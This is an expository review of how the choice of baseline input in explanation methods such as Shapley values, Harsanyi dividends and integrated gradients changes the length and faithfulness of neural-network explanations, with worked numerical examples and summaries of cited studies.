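# How the choice of baseline input affects the complexity of explanations of neural networks

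## What a baseline is and how the complexity of an explanation is counted

A baseline is a value that an explanation method substitutes for part of a neural network's input, or for one of the network's internal activations, to represent that part's absence. Many methods for explaining single predictions depend on a baseline. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists 26 methods that simulate removing features, and many of these use a substitute value. For the same network and input, changing the baseline can turn a short explanation into a long one. Length here means the number of features, combinations of features or internal connections that the explanation must list to reproduce what the network does.

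A classifier gives the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. The obvious way to test which words are responsible is to remove one and see how far the probability falls, but something has to take its place. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the second comma with a padding token (a filler normally used to make sentences the same length), and the probability falls to 0.890, even though a comma carries hardly any sentiment. With the word "a" there instead, the probability is 0.977, which suggests that most of the fall came from the padding token rather than the loss of the comma.

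To fix this, they averaged over the words that BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, predicted as likely in that position. For words that the dataset's annotators had labelled neutral, the average score over 500 explanations was 0.053 with this averaging and 0.175 with the filler. Listing every word above a fixed score will therefore tend to produce a longer list with the filler, even though the classifier is the same.

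### Masked samples and the usual baselines

Let N be the set of the network's n input variables, numbered 1 to n. Each variable i has an original value x_i and a chosen baseline value r_i. For any subset S of N, the masked sample x_S keeps the original values of the variables in S and replaces the others with their baseline values. There are 2^n such samples, from the original input x_N to the fully masked x_∅. Let v(x_S) be the network's output on x_S, expressed as a single number. For classifiers, this is often the log-odds of the correct class.

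The usual baselines all leave something in or add something:

- Zero: a black pixel or an all-zero word vector. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defends it as "reasonable, although arbitrary", since networks often give an output near zero for a zero input. It adds black spots to images, and it does nothing to a pixel that was black already. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes the general form of this problem: a placeholder can look exactly like an ordinary value.
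- Mean: the variable's average over the dataset. It adds grey patches, and, according to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), it may leave the information in place where a pixel was close to average to begin with.
- Blur: a smoothed copy of the image. It takes out fine detail and leaves coarse shapes. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) adds that blurring presupposes neighbouring features, which the columns of a table may not have.
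- Random draws from the data: values from other samples, with an average over many draws. The draws ignore the visible variables, so they add combinations that never occur together in reality.
- Conditional draws: values that fit the visible variables. The masked samples stay realistic, but whatever the visible variables reveal about the hidden ones stays in, and someone has to model the data first.
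- A mask token, for text: a special symbol meaning "blank". It adds an unfamiliar symbol unless the network learned in training to read it as a blank.

Researchers disagree about whether a mask token is a suitable baseline. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, hold that it removes a word's meaning without making the sentence unlike what the model was trained on. Kim and colleagues had left it out of their comparison because their classifiers were not trained with it. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a diffusion language model learns by predicting masked tokens at every position, so its mask token comes to represent the absence of information. Autoregressive models, which predict the next token, have no such trained baseline. Wang and colleagues explained GPT-2, OPT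 and LLaMA models, which are autoregressive, so their defence of the mask token looks weak for those models.

We usually can't check how close a baseline comes to real absence, but we can for models that take both an image and a text, because they can also run on the text alone. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of removing the whole image, using Qwen3-VL-4B and 100 yes-or-no questions about images. It measures how far the resulting answers are from the text-only answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Blocking attention to the image tokens, so that the model computes without them, gave a divergence of 0.37. Every substitute for the image gave a higher one: 1.38 for the mean embedding, 1.45 for the padding embedding, 2.72 for a black image, 3.14 for a blurred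 one and 3.27 for a grey one.

In the same experiment, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also scored how much each answer relied on the text. The 100 samples ranked in nearly the same order under all six methods (rank correlations with attention blocking were at least 0.947), but the average score was −0.33 with attention blocking and −0.61 with the mean embedding. A count of features above a fixed cut-off depends on the level of the scores, so it could change even if their ranking doesn't.

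Masking many variables at once moves the input further from the data the network was trained on. In *Double Trouble* (2021), deleting one word lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy by 3.52 points, and deleting about half the words lowered it by 16.38. Some of that loss reflects missing information, since the deleted half will often include words that convey the sentiment. But *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found, from the network's internal representations, that heavily masked sentences frequently fall outside the training distribution, and that they fall further outside it as more tokens are masked. This matters for everything below because most subsets of a large set of variables contain roughly half of them.

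### Shapley values and Harsanyi dividends

An attribution gives each variable a score for its contribution to the output. The Shapley value is a widely used attribution that comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the variables are the players. Imagine adding them to the fully masked sample one at a time, in random order; the Shapley value of variable i is the average change in the output at the moment when i arrives. As a formula:

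φ_i = sum over all S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(x_{S∪{i}}) − v(x_S) ]

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, sets out four conditions, and only this rule satisfies all four: the scores add up to v(x_N) − v(x_∅), interchangeable variables get equal scores, a variable that never changes v gets zero, and the scores are linear in v. The conditions determine the scores for a given v, but they don't determine v itself, which depends on the baseline.

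The Harsanyi dividend, also from game theory, gives a number to every set of variables. It measures what the set contributes jointly, after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets:

w_S = sum over all S' ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |S'|) · v(x_S')

For a single variable, the dividend is v(x_{1}) − v(x_∅), and for a pair it is v(x_{1,2}) − v(x_{1}) − v(x_{2}) + v(x_∅). A set with a non-zero dividend is a pattern, and it works like a logical AND because masking any one member removes the whole effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of "green hand", which means a beginner. Neither word has that meaning alone, but together they push a language model towards that answer.

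The function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ illustrates both quantities. Its output at x = (1, 1) is 5. The table shows explanations of this output for two baselines, zero and one half.

| Visible variables | Output, baseline (0, 0) | Dividend | Output, baseline (0.5, 0.5) | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |

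With the zero baseline, the pair's dividend is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. Each variable's Shapley value here is the average of what it adds when it is included first and when it is included second. For x₁ this is the average of 2 − 0 and 5 − 1, which is 3, and for x₂ it is the average of 1 − 0 and 5 − 2, which is 2. The dividends give the same values, because the Shapley value always splits each dividend equally among the members of its set. Each variable therefore gets its own dividend plus half of the pair's, which is 2 + 1 for x₁ and 1 + 1 for x₂. With the baseline of one half, the Shapley values are 1.75 and 1.25.

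In both halves of the table, the output on any row equals the sum of the dividends of all subsets of the visible variables. For example, when only x₁ is visible under the second baseline, the output is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, proved that this holds for any network on all 2^n masked samples. The proof sums w_S over all subsets S of a visible set T and collects the terms that contain v(x_L) for each subset L of T. If L is smaller than T by k variables, the coefficient of v(x_L) is the alternating sum of the binomial coefficients of k, which equals (1 − 1)^k, or zero. The only remaining term is the one with L = T, which is v(x_T).

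That argument holds for any baseline, so the dividends match the network's outputs exactly even when the baseline is absurd. The exact match therefore cannot be used to choose a baseline. But the choice of baseline changes how the total divides among the patterns, and hence how many of them are too large to ignore.

Dividends can also show what a given baseline leaves in an image or adds to it. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, masked random parts of images and added up the absolute sizes of all the dividends that remained. They subtracted the total for white noise and divided the result by the total for the original image. Good masking should bring this ratio towards zero. On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), it was 1.17 for zero, 0.42 for blur, 0.38 for conditional draws and 0.30 for the mean. The ratio above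 1 means that blacking out parts of a digit left a larger total than the whole digit had. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the mean did worst, at 0.80, and conditional draws did best, at 0.40. The test used only 20 images per dataset, but the baselines ranked differently on the two datasets, which is a reason to doubt that any fixed baseline is best everywhere.

Conditional draws do fairly well on that test. Covert and colleagues also defend them on principle, arguing that no other way of removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that conditional draws credit variables the model never uses. In one of their examples, the model computes y² and ignores x, but in the data a rare high value of x always accompanies a rare high value of y. At x = 5, y = 5, conditional draws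 split the credit equally between x and y, 11.25 each. They saw the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten inputs. Conditional draws gave the other seven non-zero scores, while a fixed baseline gave them zero.

The two sides want to explain different things. x deserves some credit if the explanation is meant to show what information the data contain about the prediction, since x does predict y. It deserves none if the explanation is meant to show what the network computes, and listing it then makes the explanation longer than it should be. When the goal is to count what a network uses, Sundararajan and Najmi have the stronger argument.

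### Counting, and the faithfulness behind a count

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of features with a score above some threshold. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) uses entropy instead, which needs no threshold. It divides each score's absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values, so that the shares p_i add up to 1, and defines complexity as −Σ p_i ln p_i. This is zero when only one feature has a nonzero score, and ln n when n features share the total equally. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the same measure to language models, after shortening all the explanations in a comparison to the same length.

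When an explanation consists of patterns, one can measure its complexity by counting the salient ones, those whose dividend exceeds a threshold τ in absolute value. Wang and colleagues instead compute the entropy of the dividends and their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is high when a few patterns account for most of the total effect.

If an explanation is a graph, we can measure its complexity by counting nodes and edges. Ren, Li and colleagues draw a node for each variable and each pattern, and edges from each pattern to its members. They also draw a separate node for any group of variables that appears in several patterns. A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour on its own. Its nodes are components of the network, and its edges are the connections between them.

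These measures can disagree. In the table above, a threshold of 0.75 gives three salient patterns under the zero baseline and two under the baseline of one half (excluding the empty set, which is only a constant), so the second explanation is simpler by that count. But the entropy of the Shapley values rises slightly, from 0.673 to 0.679, so the second explanation is slightly more complex by that measure. A claim that some baseline gives simpler explanations is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

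A count is also incomplete without a level of faithfulness, because deleting parts of an explanation always shortens it. The strictest test of faithfulness is the squared error between the explanation and the network over all the masked samples. Suppose we keep only the two Shapley values from the example and predict each output as v(x_∅) plus the scores of the visible variables. Under the zero baseline, this predicts 3 for x₁ alone and 2 for x₂ alone. The true outputs are 2 and 1, so both predictions are too high by 1. Under the baseline of one half, both predictions miss by only 0.25. Both explanations consist of two numbers, but the one with the baseline of one half is much closer to the function.

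Bhatt and colleagues use a looser test. They mask random sets of features and compute the correlation between the sum of the masked scores and the resulting drop in the output. Ren, Li and colleagues also report a ratio of explained effects, which is the total absolute size of the kept dividends divided by that total plus the absolute gap between the sum of the kept dividends and the full output. If we keep the patterns {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} under the zero baseline and drop {x₂}, the ratio is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Because the ratio is computed only on the unmasked input, two large dropped patterns with opposite signs cancel out and leave it at 1, although the explanation now fails on masked samples.

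In their experiments, 10 to 100 patterns were enough to approximate most networks, and the numbers of nodes and edges rose as they required a higher ratio. A count of thirty patterns could therefore describe a simple network explained closely or a complicated one explained badly. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) builds a requirement of this kind into the count by defining effective complexity as the smallest number of top-ranked features needed to keep the expected loss within a stated tolerance. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) discusses this measure alongside the entropy measure and says that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match what people mean by complexity.

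A count at a stated faithfulness can still mislead when the baselines differ, because the masked samples then differ too. Sarpong and Commey explain the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each variable gets a score of one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, so the number of features falls from two to one and the entropy from 0.69 to zero. The shorter explanation is exact on all four of its masked samples, but only because x₁ has the same value in the baseline as in the input, so masking never changes it. If the baseline equals the whole input, the explanation has no patterns and no error. Ren, Li and colleagues search for baselines that give fewer patterns, but they keep each baseline value within a tenth of a standard deviation of the variable's mean, so the search can copy the input only where the input is already close to average.

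## Integrated gradients: how the reference image changes which features count

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that compares an input with one baseline input, which for images is usually a black picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to fix a problem with plain gradients. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a variable changes slightly, and it can be zero for a variable that matters a great deal. The paper's example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

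Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline r to the input x, then multiplies the average by the distance the variable moved:

IG_i = (x_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x_i)(r + α(x − r)) dα

In the example, with r = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. For a photograph and a black baseline, the path is a series of pictures that brighten from black to the original. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a sum over 20 to 300 steps usually comes within 5% of the integral.

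The scores always add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. This property holds for every baseline, as does the exact match of the Harsanyi dividends, so it can't help in choosing one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out more generally in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of scores add up to the same prediction.

Shapley values have the same sum as integrated gradients, but they are computed by changing variables from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, whereas integrated gradients changes all the variables together. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes half to each variable. The number of features in an explanation can therefore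 depend on the method even when the baseline stays the same.

### One product, three baselines

The function f = x₁x₂ has an output of 12 at the point (3, 4). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages (4 + r₂)/2 along the path, so x₁ scores (3 − r₁)(4 + r₂)/2. Similarly, x₂ scores (4 − r₂)(3 + r₁)/2. The last column of the table gives the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few features have most of the total.

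| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.69 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.64 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. The third is the simplest explanation, but it leaves out x₁, even though halving x₁ would halve the output. As in Sarpong and Commey's product example, x₁ equals its baseline, and here the factor x_i − r_i makes its score zero, however the network uses it.

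### Zero output and no signal

Sundararajan and colleagues gave two criteria for a baseline. The first is that the network's output on it should be near zero. By completeness, the scores then add up to approximately the output itself, so we can read them as dividing up the prediction without mentioning the baseline. All three baselines in the table meet this criterion, so we can't use it to choose between them.

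The second requirement is that the baseline should contain no signal. Their example is a picture of a microscope, altered very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. This picture would meet the first requirement as a baseline for explaining an elephant picture, but the pixels' scores would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration. Black images and images of random noise both contain no objects. They preferred black for a visual reason, which is that it can give cleaner pictures of edges. For text they used all-zero word vectors, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

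"No signal" is harder to define for other kinds of data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Zero would be one of the most dangerous values, but if a patient's reading were zero, a zero baseline would give blood sugar no credit for the model's prediction of danger.

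### Baselines for images

The same thing happens with colours. With a black baseline, the explanation for an image of a killer whale leaves out the animal's dark parts. A white baseline leaves out white pixels, and any other single-colour baseline leaves out pixels of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternatives using Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

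The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is further from its actual value, so no pixel can match its baseline. But the resulting image looks like a harsh negative of the photograph and carries a lot of information about the original, so it fails the requirement that a baseline contain no signal.

A blurred copy of the image looks more like missing information, but blurring hardly changes a pixel that is similar to its neighbours, so smooth areas get little credit and fine detail gets a lot. Explanations of pictures with large plain areas should therefore be short, whether or not the network uses those areas. Using random noise as the baseline doesn't give fine detail extra credit, but some pixels will happen to be close to their baseline values, and these show up as specks of low importance.

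A maximum-entropy baseline is an input for which the network gives every class equal probability. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tried it alongside black and white images and concluded that the best baseline depends on the application. They scored human concepts such as "striped" or "red" instead of pixels, so we can learn little from their work about how many pixels an explanation would need.

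### Averaging over many baselines

If each single baseline has its own blind spot, one obvious remedy is to average the scores over many baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues describe expected gradients, a version that draws its baselines from the training images. The range of values a pixel takes in those images then represents its absence. A pixel that matches one baseline will differ from most of the others, so it can still get credit.

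Averaging the scores from several baselines can spread the credit over more features. In the product example, the baseline (3, 0) gives the scores (0, 12), and the baseline (0, 4) gives (12, 0). Their average is (6, 6), which raises the entropy from 0 to 0.69. More generally, when no score is negative, the entropy of the averaged scores is at least a weighted average of the separate entropies.

Negative scores can reverse this. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 0), the baseline (0, 1) gives the scores (1, −1) and the baseline (0, −1) gives (1, 1). Both explanations give the two features scores of equal size, but their average is (1, 0), which uses only the first feature. Real image explanations contain scores of both signs, so finding out which effect is larger requires measurement.

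In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) measured a related property, the noisiness of the maps. They used 1,000 photographs and two image classifiers. They measured noisiness by total variation, which is the average difference between neighbouring pixels' scores, combined over several image sizes. They also ran a removal test, replacing the highest-scoring regions with random noise one after another and tracking the network's score for its predicted class. Lower numbers are better on both measures.

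| Baseline | Variation, DenseNet121 | Removal, DenseNet121 | Variation, ResNet152 | Removal, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.52 | 23.63 | 1.51 | 22.87 |
| One noise image | 1.62 | 21.51 | 1.54 | 21.05 |
| Average of 5 noise images | 1.52 | 21.54 | 1.43 | 20.99 |
| Average of 20 noise images | 1.39 | 21.43 | 1.32 | 21.02 |

Averaging over twenty noise images instead of one cut the variation by about 14% on both networks and barely changed the removal scores. The maps became smoother and, by the removal test, no less faithful.

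A smoother map may still give credit to more pixels. Suppose a strip of six pixels has the scores 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The differences between neighbours add up to 5, and three pixels have credit. With the scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, the differences add up to only 1, but five pixels have credit. The drop in variation could therefore occur even if credit spread to more pixels, so it doesn't show whether the number of features rose or fell.

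Goh and colleagues also tried a variant that takes gradients at random points scattered around the input, tuning the width of the scatter separately for each photograph. On DenseNet121, tuning for smoothness gave a variation of 0.99 and a removal score of 22.14, while tuning for the removal test gave 1.14 and 19.55. ResNet152 showed the same trade-off. Choosing reference points to make the map as smooth as possible made it somewhat less faithful, at least by the removal test.

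### Pictures and removal tests

Much of the other evidence about averaged baselines consists of pictures. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background, and shows example maps. That would fit with averaging spreading the credit, but a picture can't show whether the background is also irrelevant to the network's output.

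Sturmfels and colleagues built an example in which a viewer who judged maps by how sensible they look would choose the wrong one. They used images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced maps that traced the digits and looked more sensible than the correct ones. For the digit 0 the corner is black, so a black baseline would give it a score of exactly zero even though the network relies on it.

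Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, averaged integrated gradients over baselines that each keep some patches of the original image and set the rest to a default value, imitating how Shapley values add variables in different orders. In their example, the resulting map kept to a bird's outline, while the zero and mean baselines also highlighted areas outside it. But when they removed the top-scoring pixels from 500 images, the network's predictions changed about as much as they did with the zero and mean baselines.

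One problem with removal tests is that they also depend on a baseline. In tests on 1,000 images, Sturmfels and colleagues found that averages over training images and uniform noise did well at picking out important pixels. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. They wondered whether noise baselines would similarly benefit from replacing pixels with noise. Goh and colleagues did replace regions with noise, and the noise baselines beat the black baseline by about two points. Some of that advantage may come from using noise in both the baseline and the test.

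Sturmfels and colleagues also tried removing a square around the centre of each map. All the baselines then did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

### The 2025 guidelines

For networks that choose between two classes, *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* recommends a baseline on the decision boundary, the set of inputs to which the network gives a probability of 0.5. The baseline should be the point closest to the input that is both on this boundary and within the range of the real data.

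This seems to contradict the advice that the output at the baseline should be near zero. The conflict largely disappears if the output is log-odds, because a probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero. If the output is a probability, a value near zero means that a two-class network is confident of the other class, so the baseline is not neutral.

The argument for using the closest boundary point as the baseline is that a path from a distant baseline may cross the boundary several times and include gradients from parts of it that have little to do with the input. A path from the closest point leaves the boundary at a right angle, in the same direction as the gradient. Each variable's change along the path then has the same sign as its gradient, so every score is positive or zero.

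The effect of the baseline can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier with log-odds w·x + b. If the baseline is the closest point on the decision boundary, it differs from the input by a multiple of w, so feature i's share of the total score is w_i² divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the log-odds are 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. With a zero baseline, the input (0, 3) gets the scores (0, 3) and the input (3, 0) gets (6, 0), so each explanation consists of one feature. With the closest boundary point, the scores are (1.6, 0.4) and (4, 1). Both inputs then have the same 80–20 split, with an entropy of 0.50 nats instead of 0.

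For linear classifiers, the recommended baseline therefore removes the blind spot by giving credit to every variable the classifier uses. But the explanation is longer, and each variable's share of the credit is the same for every input. Schrouff and colleagues derived a formula of the same form for concepts, using a maximum-entropy baseline in a network's last layer.

The guidelines' method for finding boundary points in a real network starts from a data sample and checks which class the network predicts. It then picks a random sample of the opposite class and moves towards it, by a step that shrinks as the probability approaches 0.5. It repeats this until it reaches the boundary, collects many such points and uses the one closest to the input.

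They tested this on four synthetic datasets. One had two features and 2,000 samples in four clusters, another had two features and formed a spiral, and a third had three features. The fourth contained 2,500 imitation brain images with 5,290 pixels each, of which 53 carried the signal before the researchers blurred the images. The classifiers were between 97.9% and 99.5% accurate. The boundary points agreed with those from SplineCAM, a method that computes the boundary exactly in two dimensions, on both two-feature datasets.

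These figures describe the datasets and the classifiers. The evidence about the explanations is in plots and maps, which show only positive scores for the recommended baseline and both positive and negative scores for others. Having scores of one sign makes an explanation easier to read but not shorter. The researchers knew where the 53 informative pixels were, so they could have counted how many pixels each baseline needed to cover them, but they don't report this count.

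I expect problems with photographs, which the guidelines leave for later work. The closest boundary point to a photograph may be the same picture with a tiny adversarial change, much like the altered picture of a microscope that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. Requiring the baseline to resemble real data and moving towards real samples should both help, but synthetic datasets can't show whether that is enough.

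### A baseline as a question

Using the closest point on the boundary as the baseline can also be read as asking what separates this input from the nearest borderline case. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) take this view of baselines in general in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, writing that an explicit baseline "states the question being asked".

In 2023, Mamalakis and colleagues studied a network that estimates the average global temperature from a map of temperatures. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the explanation addresses why the network predicted 15.4°C and not 0°C, and it highlights broad areas of the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, it addresses why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and it highlights land and mid-latitude oceans. With a map for 2025, it addresses why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025, and all the scores are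 small. The number of regions scoring above a fixed threshold would probably be lowest with the 2025 baseline, because there is a smaller difference to explain.

Higgs and colleagues' own experiment uses Lorenz-63, a simple chaotic system described by three equations. They trained a network to forecast its three variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). Because they knew the equations, they could replace the network's gradients with the true derivatives in the formulas of several explanation methods. This gave them a physical reference for each family of methods. For integrated gradients they used the system's mean state as the baseline.

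Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. For the two families that divide up a prediction, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the matching reference, leaving out one variant, and at 0.19 to 0.33 with those of the other family's reference. So even with the physics fully known, there was no single correct attribution to compare every method with. The experiment varied the method but kept one baseline for integrated gradients, so the evidence about baselines specifically comes more from the temperature example and the formula itself.

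In the product example, integrated gradients with the baseline (3, 0) explains why the output is 12 rather than 0, given that x₁ is already 3. "Because of x₂" is a correct and complete answer. It is shorter than the answer for (0, 0) because it leaves out the contribution of x₁. Researchers who compare the complexity of explanations under different baselines are therefore often comparing answers to different questions, and the shortest answer may be to the narrowest question.

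Some baselines still produce comparisons that aren't useful. Few doctors, for example, would want to know how a patient differs from someone with no blood sugar, which is the comparison a zero baseline makes. Higgs and colleagues add that the system may never reach its mean state, and that the straight path between two realistic states can pass through physically unrealistic ones. Integrated gradients includes the gradients from those unrealistic states in its scores.

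## Simple functions: why a wrong baseline multiplies the patterns

No one can write down the correct baseline for a photograph classifier, but for some simple functions the formula itself suggests one. Ren, Zhou and colleagues used such functions to show how a wrong baseline can lengthen an explanation by splitting one pattern into many smaller ones. Their argument covers products of the form

f(x) = c (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) ⋯ (x_m − d_m)

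where c and d₁ to d_m are constants. If any variable x_j equals d_j, the output is zero whatever the other variables are, just as a pattern has no effect once a member is masked. They therefore take d_j to be the correct baseline value for x_j.

### How one pattern becomes many

Masking variable j changes its factor from x_j − d_j to r_j − d_j, where r_j is the baseline value. We can therefore write the original factor as a leftover, which is still there after masking, plus a change, which masking takes away:

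x_j − d_j = (r_j − d_j) + (x_j − r_j)

Multiplying out all m factors gives 2^m terms, because each factor contributes either its leftover or its change. The term that uses the changes of the variables in a set S and the leftovers of all the others is

c · ∏_{j in S} (x_j − r_j) · ∏_{j not in S} (r_j − d_j)

This term is the Harsanyi dividend of S. Masking a variable sets its change to zero, which leaves only the terms whose set S contains no masked variables. The output on any masked sample is the sum of these remaining terms, and the dividends are the only numbers for which this holds on every masked sample.

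If r_j equals d_j, the leftover for variable j is zero, and so is the dividend of every set without j. When all the baseline values are correct, only the set of all m variables has a non-zero dividend, and that dividend is the whole output (Remark 2 in the paper). When m′ of the values are wrong, a pattern must contain every variable with a correct value and can contain any selection of the m′ others, which allows up to 2^m′ patterns (Theorem 3). A pattern of k variables includes k − (m − m′) variables with wrong values, so the number of patterns of size k is the binomial coefficient "m′ choose k − m + m′" (Theorem 4). For example, with five variables and three wrong values, there is one pattern of size 2, three of size 3, three of size 4 and one of size 5.

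These theorems count every nonzero dividend, including any too small to be salient. Dropping variable j from a pattern multiplies the dividend by (r_j − d_j)/(x_j − r_j). A baseline value r_j that is only slightly wrong therefore adds only patterns with small dividends, but one closer to the input x_j than to d_j adds patterns with dividends of larger magnitude than those of the patterns they came from.

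One of the paper's test functions is x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ with every input equal to 1, for which the correct baseline is all zeros. With a baseline of 0.5 for every variable, each of the 32 subsets, including the empty one, has a dividend of 1/32. With the baseline (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.1), 16 subsets have non-zero dividends, but only four of these exceed 0.05. The largest, 0.39, is for the subset of all variables except x₃, whose baseline is closer to 1 than to 0, and the second largest, 0.26, is for all five variables.

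### The example at (3, 4)

Ren, Zhou and colleagues also work through f = c(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the point (3, 4), where the output is c. With the baseline (1, 1), the first factor splits into its baseline value of −1 and a change of 2, and the second into a baseline value of −2 and a change of 3.

| | Baseline (2, 3) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend of the empty set | 0 | 2c |
| Dividend of {x₁} | 0 | −4c |
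| Dividend of {x₂} | 0 | −3c |
| Dividend of {x₁, x₂} | c | 6c |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.5c | −c |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.5c | 0 |

The Shapley values in the last column, which the paper calls incorrect, correctly answer a different question: why the function's output is c instead of 2c, its value at (1, 1).

A better argument against the baseline (1, 1) is that it gives less accurate predictions when we keep only the two scores. They predict 2c − c = c when only x₁ is visible, but the true output is −2c. They predict 2c when only x₂ is visible, but the true output is −c. Both predictions are off by 3c, compared with only 0.5c under the baseline (2, 3). In this example, the baseline with fewer patterns also gives the more faithful short explanation.

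A single wrong baseline value can distort the scores too. Another of their functions is −4.23x₁x₂x₄x₅x₆(x₇ − 0.63)x₈, again with every input equal to 1. A zero baseline is correct for every variable except x₇, so it produces two patterns, one of all seven variables with a dividend of −4.23 and one of the six without x₇ with a dividend of 2.66. The correct baseline gives each variable a score of −0.22, while the zero baseline gives x₇ a score of −0.60 and each of the others −0.16.

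### Two products that share a variable

The argument becomes weaker when a variable appears in more than one product. Take f = (x₁ − 1)x₂ + (x₁ − 3)x₃ at (4, 1, 1), where the output is 4. The correct baseline value for x₁ is 1 in the first product and 3 in the second, so no single value is correct for both. Dividends are additive, so we can compute them for each product separately and add the results.

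| Baseline | {x₂} | {x₃} | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁, x₃} | Patterns | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4, 1, −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3, 1.5, −0.5 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 2.5, 0.5 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0, 3, 1 |

The formula contains two products, but a baseline gives two or fewer patterns only if it copies at least one value from the input. If no baseline value equals its input value, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} both have non-zero dividends. The dividend of {x₂} is zero only if the baseline of x₁ is 1, and that of {x₃} only if it is 3, so at least one of them is also non-zero, which makes at least three patterns. The last row has two patterns because the baseline of x₁ is 4, its input value, which leaves x₁ out of the explanation.

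The baselines (1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0) both give three patterns, but x₃ lowers the output under one baseline and raises it under the other. Counting patterns gives no reason to prefer either result.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues give an example of such a case, in which 0.5 and −0.5 are equally good baselines for the same variable. They also tested their method on functions from a 2018 paper by Tsang and colleagues, where they could assign a correct baseline to only 61 of the 92 variables. They left out the other 31 because each either took part in no pattern or belonged to several patterns that needed different baselines. Variables that need more than one baseline are the hard cases, and a trained network probably has many of them.

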